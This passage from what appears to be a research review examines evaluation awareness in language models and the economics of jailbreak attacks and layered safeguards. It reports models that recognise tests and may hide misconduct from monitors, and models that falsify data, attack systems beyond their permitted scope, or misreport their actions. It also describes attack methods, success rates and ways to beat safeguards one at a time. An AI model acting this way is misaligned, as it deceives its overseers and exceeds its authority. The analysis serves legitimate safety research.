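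The models rarely mentioned being tested. Another language model found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The internal signal also poorly predicted which prompts would make a model mention a test, with a rank correlation below 0.19 in every case. Yet when Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations of two Olmo models and the smaller Qwen model towards the "test" side, all three mentioned testing more often. A developer who reads only a model's written reasoning could therefore miss much of its evaluation awareness.

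The internal signal may overstate the models' awareness of being tested. Published test questions differ from ordinary conversations in style and subject, so a model could distinguish the two without recognising that the questions were a test.

Heidari and colleagues also followed the Olmo models through successive stages of training. In the larger model, the share of answers with at least a slight sign of evaluation awareness rose from 0.9% before fine-tuning to 3.4% after the first stage and 6.1% in the final reasoning model. These were ordinary stages of training, so evaluation awareness can grow without adversarial training. Finding it in an adversarially trained model is therefore not enough to show that adversarial training caused it.

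Researchers also measure evaluation awareness in ways that may not be comparable. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that different tests measure only partly related things, and that safety claims should specify which one they refer to.

Anthropic has reported the same problem in its own models. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model's safety tests, says that the model did better than its predecessor on most measures of alignment and mentioned being evaluated significantly more often. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading, "not always verbalized". It had also noted "some concerning hints related to evaluation awareness" in Claude Opus 4.8. The critique *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the tests of that model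 underestimated its awareness, partly because they missed reasoning that never appeared in the text.

Better scores and greater awareness of being tested could appear together either because training taught the model to behave well only in tests, or because each new model is both better behaved and more perceptive.

One way to tell whether training removed bad behaviour or taught the model to hide it is to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether it behaves worse. thezvi's commentary *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that doing this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. The model may have been behaving well partly because it recognised the tests, but the intervention may also have disturbed other parts of its reasoning. In experiments by Heidari and colleagues, strong interventions of a similar kind made one model return empty answers.

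### GPT-6 Astra in tests

The most detailed recent evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and added a forbidden shortcut, a separate system the model had no permission to attack. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, substantially attacked that system in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra's training had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, but OpenAI says it did not build training environments to target this test. If the result is genuine, the training corrected Astra's behaviour in a situation it had not covered.

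*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the setting was contrived and that Astra probably recognised this, since it discussed grading in its reasoning in about half the runs. OpenAI says most of that discussion concerned whether the problem was deliberately impossible. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about how the shortcut had been set up, so some awareness of the test evidently did not stop that model from attacking. Astra's clean result may still depend on it recognising the test more fully than Sol did.

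In a second test with more realistic material, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with a language model simulating the tools, and had each model produce the final turn. A monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

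The awareness that Astra wrote down therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unwritten awareness might. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than earlier models to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The monitor relied on that reasoning, so fewer flags could mean that Astra misbehaved less or that it left less evidence of misbehaviour.

Outside testers at Apollo Research were cautious for similar reasons. In one of their simulations, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest setting. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned.

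The UK's AI Security Institute had the opposite difficulty, because Astra misbehaved but may have known the situation wasn't real. The institute simulated hard cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded this, the test would be weaker evidence of what it would do on a real network. However, the institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope.

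Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, depending on the purpose the model infers for the test. If a model reasons about its graders during a test, OpenAI suggests treating that test much like one whose questions the model saw during training. By that standard, several of Astra's best results should count for less.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. It sometimes did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds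 that the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this improvement was not enough to make up for the failures.

A model that hid all its misconduct from its developers would have passed these tests, so the failure shows that alignment tests can still detect deception in a very capable model. It also shows that a developer will sometimes act on the results, and that good results for one version don't guarantee good results for the next. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI still had to investigate what caused the regression. Until it does, the decision to pull the launch is not evidence for or against the claim that adversarial training teaches concealment.

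## Whether attacks can be made too costly to matter

On the intermediate view, adversarial training may be adequate against outsiders even if it doesn't stop every attack, as long as a successful attack takes a lot of effort and other safeguards catch most of those that get through. Few burglars will spend a week breaking into a house that contains $100, and attackers may likewise give up when an attack takes more effort than it is worth.

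Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, borrow the idea of a work factor from computer security, meaning the computation an attacker needs to break a system. They write that "a defender's goal should not be perfect robustness" and that defenders should instead make attacks require enough computation to deter realistic attackers. OpenAI has a similar aim for prompt injection (see section 1). The other half of the view is defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that the system stays safe if some fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, list Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda among those who have endorsed defence in depth.

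### One attempt and a thousand

An attack that rarely works can still be likely to succeed at least once if the attacker makes many independent attempts. If the chance of success per attempt is 0.1%, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 2% chance of succeeding, and one who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance. To keep the second attacker's chance below 1%, developers would have to reduce the chance of success per attempt to about one in 100,000.

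If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker needs $1/p$ attempts on average, so a success costs the price of one attempt divided by $p$. If $p$ is 0.1% and each attempt costs a tenth of a cent, a success costs $1. If the company suspends accounts that send suspicious prompts, and replacing them brings the cost of each attempt to $1, a success costs $1,000. Adversarial training raises the cost of a success by lowering $p$, while limits on attempts raise it without changing the model.

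Repeated attempts are often not independent, however. An average success rate of 0.1% could mean that one request in a thousand always works and the others never do, in which case repeating a failed request is pointless. But repeated attempts can also succeed, as Best-of-N did against undefended models (section 5). A developer therefore has to measure how success grows with the number of attempts, because it can't be calculated from a single rate.

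### What more compute buys each side

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how the compute needed for a successful attack changes as attackers and defenders both increase their compute. They worked mainly with classifiers, such as spam filters, because it is clear whether an attack on one has succeeded. They tested two open model families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). The main attack was GCG, which they used to add ten tokens to the end of a text.

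Size alone was an unreliable defence. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

Adversarial training worked more consistently. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 new attacks to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples but more compute to reach a given level of robustness.

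To compare the two sides, let $D$ be the compute spent on adversarial training and $A$ the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. The results roughly follow

$$A=k\,D^{s},$$

where $k$ and $s$ are constants for a given model. For the spam filters, $s$ was below 1 at every size. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, a developer who spent 100 times as much on training would make the attacker spend only 10 times as much. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, and Howe and colleagues think that attacks might eventually cost more than defence if this trend continues. This is an extrapolation from fairly small models, and the exponent was even less favourable when the attacker used a method that training had not covered.

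In a 2024 talk, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Adam Gleave, a member of the team, described early results in which doubling the training compute doubled the attacker's costs. This was more optimistic than the published result. He also said that defence took orders of magnitude more compute than attack. He still recommended adversarial training to the largest developers, who can afford it, but thought it had to become far more efficient to be a viable defence.

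These comparisons make the defender's position look somewhat worse than it is. A developer pays for training once, whereas the attackers in this experiment had to optimise a new string of tokens for every text. Suppose $1 million of training raises the cost of each successful attack from $1 to $10. That is poor value against one attacker who wants one success, but attackers who want a million successes must spend $9 million more. If one string works on every text, though, attackers also pay to optimise it only once.

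An attacker may be able to avoid the extra effort by changing the attack slightly. Training against GCG did protect models of all sizes against BEAST, a weaker attack that doesn't use gradients. When the attacker inserted the adversarial tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, larger models kept most of their robustness and smaller ones kept less. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

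### The cheapest attack sets the price

Ehghaghi and colleagues compared how much compute three attacks needed, measured in arithmetic operations. Two of the attacks, GCG and PAIR, also appeared in section 5. The third, JailBroken, picks from eight ready-made templates, such as a role-play or an encoding of the request. The table shows the compute, in trillions of operations per request, at which each attack had succeeded on half of HarmBench's 200 requests. A dash means the attack did not reach half within ten steps.

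| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates | Templates' success rate after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 16 | 8 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 400 | 39 | 23 | 94% |
| Tulu 3, after its first stage of fine-tuning | – | – | 52 | 50% |
| Tulu 3, final version | 504 | 72 | 26 | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B | – | 31 | 21 | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189 | 45 | 25 | 83% |

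Attacking the larger Qwen2.5 model with GCG cost 20 times as much as attacking the smaller one, but using templates cost only 2.8 times as much. An attacker can choose the cheaper method, so the smaller increase matters more.

Even the 20-fold increase comes mostly from the larger model's size, not from better resistance. The model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step of the attack takes about 15 times as much compute. Only the remaining factor of about 1.3 reflects extra effort by the attacker. The template figures are distorted differently, because they include the compute used by an 8-billion-parameter judge model, which is the same whatever the target's size. But templates still succeeded on 94% of requests to the larger model, so its size gave little protection against them.

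The absolute costs are also tiny. GCG took between 3 and 10 hours to run on all 200 requests using one graphics processor, or at most three minutes per request. The other two attacks each took at most an hour, or 18 seconds per request. If the processor rents for $1 an hour, each request costs at most 5 cents with GCG and half a cent with the others. A twentyfold increase would deter very few people.

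Safety training did not always increase the compute an attack needed. Tulu 3 is an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. Template attacks needed twice as much compute against the version from the first stage of fine-tuning as against the final version, so the later stages, which had other aims as well as safety, undid some of the protection.

Qwen3-4B-SafeRL comes closer to a test of adversarial training, because its developers trained it with reinforcement learning on adversarial prompts in ordinary language. This training increased the compute needed for a PAIR attack by 43% and for a template attack by 16%, but it made the model easier to attack with GCG, which writes strings unlike anything in that training. The compute needed also varied by subject. With templates, an attacker needed about five times as much to get help with harassment as with cybercrime,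 the opposite of what a developer more worried about cybercrime would want.

Attackers can save money by preparing an attack on a cheap model and reusing it on others. Strings that Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised on the smallest Qwen2.5 model succeeded on 15% of requests to the newer Qwen3-8B, and further optimisation on the small model did little to raise that rate. Their study included no adaptive attacks or leading commercial models. An attack designed for a particular model could well cost less than the figure in the table.

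### Giving the model longer to think

Developers can also use compute for defence while the model is in use. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, let two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer before answering, with no adversarial training for the tasks. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring everything between two markers, where the attacker could insert worked examples that all gave the answer 42. More examples made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Instructions planted in web pages also stopped working in most settings.

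Longer reasoning gave much less protection against requests for dangerous help. Another language model, used as an automated attacker, found a successful prompt within a few attempts however long the target reasoned. It often removed the stated bad purpose and asked for similar information in general terms, which left it unclear whether an answer would break OpenAI's rules. Zaremba and colleagues therefore attribute the result more to a mismatch between those rules and the benchmark's grader than to a lack of robustness. Adversarial training would have the same difficulty, because developers can't train a model to apply a rule that doesn't settle the case.

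Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its rules, without knowing which of five reasoning levels it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the next three, and 22.6 at the highest. These averages rest on only 20 successful prompts per level. Redwood's adversarial training had an effect of similar size on its contractors (section 8). Doubling the work probably wouldn't stop a determined attacker, though it might discourage a casual one.

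The company pays for longer reasoning on every request, including harmless ones, although it also gets better answers. Attackers can also try to shorten the reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this and made o1-mini in particular more vulnerable. They suggest that developers watch for unusually short reasoning.

The benefit also depends on keeping the reasoning private. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed that smaller open models become more robust when they reason for longer. But when an attacker could read the intermediate reasoning, longer reasoning made the models consistently less robust. A likely reason is that a longer chain has more places where forbidden content can appear, even if the final answer is a refusal.

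Adversarial training and longer reasoning may work better together than either does alone. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data, and reports experiments in which extra reasoning helped most in models that were already robust. If so, adversarial training could increase the protection a company gets from each extra second of reasoning.

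### Three leading models in 2026

Small open models are a poor guide to what it takes to attack a leading commercial model. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports attacks on three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful requests. The attacks used HackAgent, a toolkit developed by Franco's own laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence.

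Two attacks were used on all three models. The first was a tree search like the one in section 6, limited to three steps. The second was a persuasion attack, in which a language model rewrote each request once, without feedback, using tactics such as an appeal to authority. An attack counted as successful if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classified the answer as harmful. All figures in the table are percentages.

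| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search succeeded | 8.5 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| Persuasion succeeded | 3.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| Both attacks combined | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |
| Attacks that got any answer | 91.0 | 56.1 | 76.4 |
| Tree search, answered attacks only | 10.1 | 9.7 | 12.1 |
| Persuasion, answered attacks only | 3.1 | 0.7 | 9.5 |

Some attacks that take little effort have almost stopped working. Fixed ways of disguising a request, such as encodings and role-play templates, succeeded in 0.17% of nearly 47,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Similar templates had worked on most requests to the small open models. An attacker now needs a capable language model to write the prompts, but anyone can download one.

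The newest of the three models, Fable 5.1, did worst. An attacker who used persuasion and would accept any harmful answer would get one from about every 13 requests, compared with every 237 for Fable 5. Part of this difference may be because Franco used a newer language model to write the prompts for Fable 5.1. Franco doubts that this explains the whole gap. A stronger attacker should have done better on all the tests, yet success rates on child-safety requests fell under tree search. However, a more persuasive model might help most in an attack that allows only one draft. Retesting Fable 5 with prompts from the newer model would settle the question, but nobody has done this.

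Fable 5 resisted tree search better than Opus 4.8 mostly by giving no answer. When it did answer, the search succeeded almost as often as it did against Opus 4.8. Not answering still protects against attackers, but if the model also fails to answer harmless requests, it is over-refusing, and some of the burden falls on ordinary users.

About half of the tree search's successes against the two Fable models came at its first step and few came at the third, so persistence helped the attacker less than it would have if the attempts had been independent. Franco dropped a third attack on Fable 5.1 because it cost too much. But that attack allowed up to 96 prompts for each of thousands of requests, and a criminal might need an answer to only one request.

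The models' weaknesses differed greatly by subject. Across both attacks, Opus 4.8 gave harmful help with 26.7% of requests about phishing and ransomware. Fable 5.1 gave none on those subjects, but it gave harmful help with 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation. Someone who wants ransomware can use the model that resists such requests least, so the effort required depends on the weakest suitable model available as well as on the easiest attack.

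Franco tested the models without the filters and monitoring that a company adds in its own products. These safeguards would lower the success rates in practice. But the judges saw only answers that an automatic scorer had flagged, so they could not count any success the scorer missed. The study also does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because it compares finished models that differ in many ways.

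### When safeguards fail together

Suppose a company puts two safeguards in series, each of which misses 1% of attacks. If they fail independently, 0.01% of attacks get past both, but if they fail on the same inputs, 1% do and the second safeguard adds nothing. Dung and Mai give a more extreme example with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, and 10% of the time if their failures coincide.

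Safeguards that work in different ways can still miss the same attacks, because some attacks are harder for all of them to catch. Suppose 1% of attacks are hard, and each of two safeguards misses half of those and 0.5% of the rest. Each then misses about 1% of attacks overall. Even if the two fail independently within each group, both miss about 0.25% of all attacks, which is 25 times the 0.01% expected if their failures were fully independent.

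An attacker may also be able to beat the safeguards one at a time. Suppose a random attempt has a 1% chance of getting past each of two independent safeguards. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt worked needs 10,000 attempts on average. But if the system reveals which safeguard blocked the attempt, and the attacker can keep the wording that beat the first while changing the rest, the average falls to about 200. Developers can make the safeguards more effective by not revealing which one blocked a prompt.

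*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured seven jailbreak safeguards on the same model. Without safeguards, a genetic search like the one in section 6 succeeded 74% of the time. A classifier that screened for harmful content reduced this to 3%, while a safeguard that tests altered copies of a prompt reduced it only to 65%. The other five had no clear effect, so the seven layers offered little more protection against this attack than the classifier alone. A second kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past the classifier 19% of the time.

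Wherever the comparison was precise enough to tell, more attacks got through the whole stack than the combined results for the separate safeguards predicted. The stack also wrongly refused 83% of the harmless test prompts, compared with a predicted 60%. Variation in the difficulty of the requests accounted for 71% of the association between the safeguards other than the classifier, much as in the example of hard and easy attacks.

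Safeguards bought from different companies may not fail independently. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models from different vendors gave the same wrong answer in most cases where both were wrong.

Dung and Mai examined whether seven alignment techniques, which aim to make the model itself safe, would fail under the same conditions. They considered seven conditions that might cause failure, such as a sudden jump in ability or a model that learns early in training to fake good behaviour. Learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one all take few extra resources to add to existing training, but they shared nearly all their weaknesses. Debate between AI systems and editing a model's internal representations had weaknesses that overlapped less.

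Dung and Mai reached these judgements by argument and call them exploratory. Adversarial training is not among the seven techniques, but it usually relies on similar fine-tuning and on a judge of the model's behaviour, so it probably shares some of their weaknesses. For instance, if a model learns to fake good behaviour, combining adversarial training with learning from human feedback might be little better than using either alone.

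Safeguards outside the model are more likely to fail in different ways. A classifier can check prompts before the model reads them and answers before the user sees them. When a jailbreak spreads online, rapid retraining can shorten how long it works. Both complement adversarial training but don't replace it, because adaptive attackers beat most of the filters in section 5, and retraining comes too late to stop the first people who use a jailbreak.

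### Which harms have a price

Making attacks more expensive is enough when each success gains the attacker little and does limited damage. Suppose each successful jailbreak gets a spammer a batch of messages that earns $2. Spamming is then profitable if a jailbreak costs 10 cents, but not if it costs $5. The same reasoning applies to insults, plagiarised essays, and many frauds for which a person could write the text at little cost. A company can tolerate some successful attacks in these cases, and doubling or tripling their price may prevent a good deal of harm.

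Making prompt injection less likely to succeed may deter some attacks but not others. An attacker who plants an instruction to pay $50 may give up if it works only once in 10,000 visits, but the same success rate could be very profitable if the agent controls a company's bank account. Limiting what the agent may spend without asking its user reduces the attacker's gain, which has the same effect as making the attack more expensive. The limit also works however the attacker words the injection.

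Raising the price of an attack is a weak defence when a single success is extremely valuable. A group seeking instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands would pay for a million attempts if necessary, and it can copy the answer once it has one. Gleave makes the related point that capable models are harder to exploit but also more valuable to exploit. If a company doubles an attacker's costs while its models become ten times as useful to the attacker, attacks become more worthwhile.

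*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. To meet it, a system needs at least two safeguards that don't fail for the same reason. If one cleverly worded prompt gets past the trained model, the filter and the monitor, that is in effect a single failure.

Suppose people make 10,000 serious attempts a year to get such help, and a company has two safeguards that each miss 1%. About one attempt a year succeeds if the safeguards fail independently, and about 100 do if they fail on the same inputs. Even one success a year is unacceptable for a weapon that could kill thousands. Reducing the expected number to one in a hundred years would require the safeguards together to miss no more than one attempt in a million. By the calculation in section 8, testers would need about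 three million trials without a failure to support a claim of that miss rate, and the trials would have to include attacks as good as the real ones.

This reasoning about price does not apply to a model's own harmful acts. Making jailbreaks expensive does not deter the accounting agent that finds an unmonitored account, because the agent does not have to pay for attempts or risk losing a user account. Separate safeguards can still help, such as requiring a person to approve every transfer, provided that the agent can't deceive that person.
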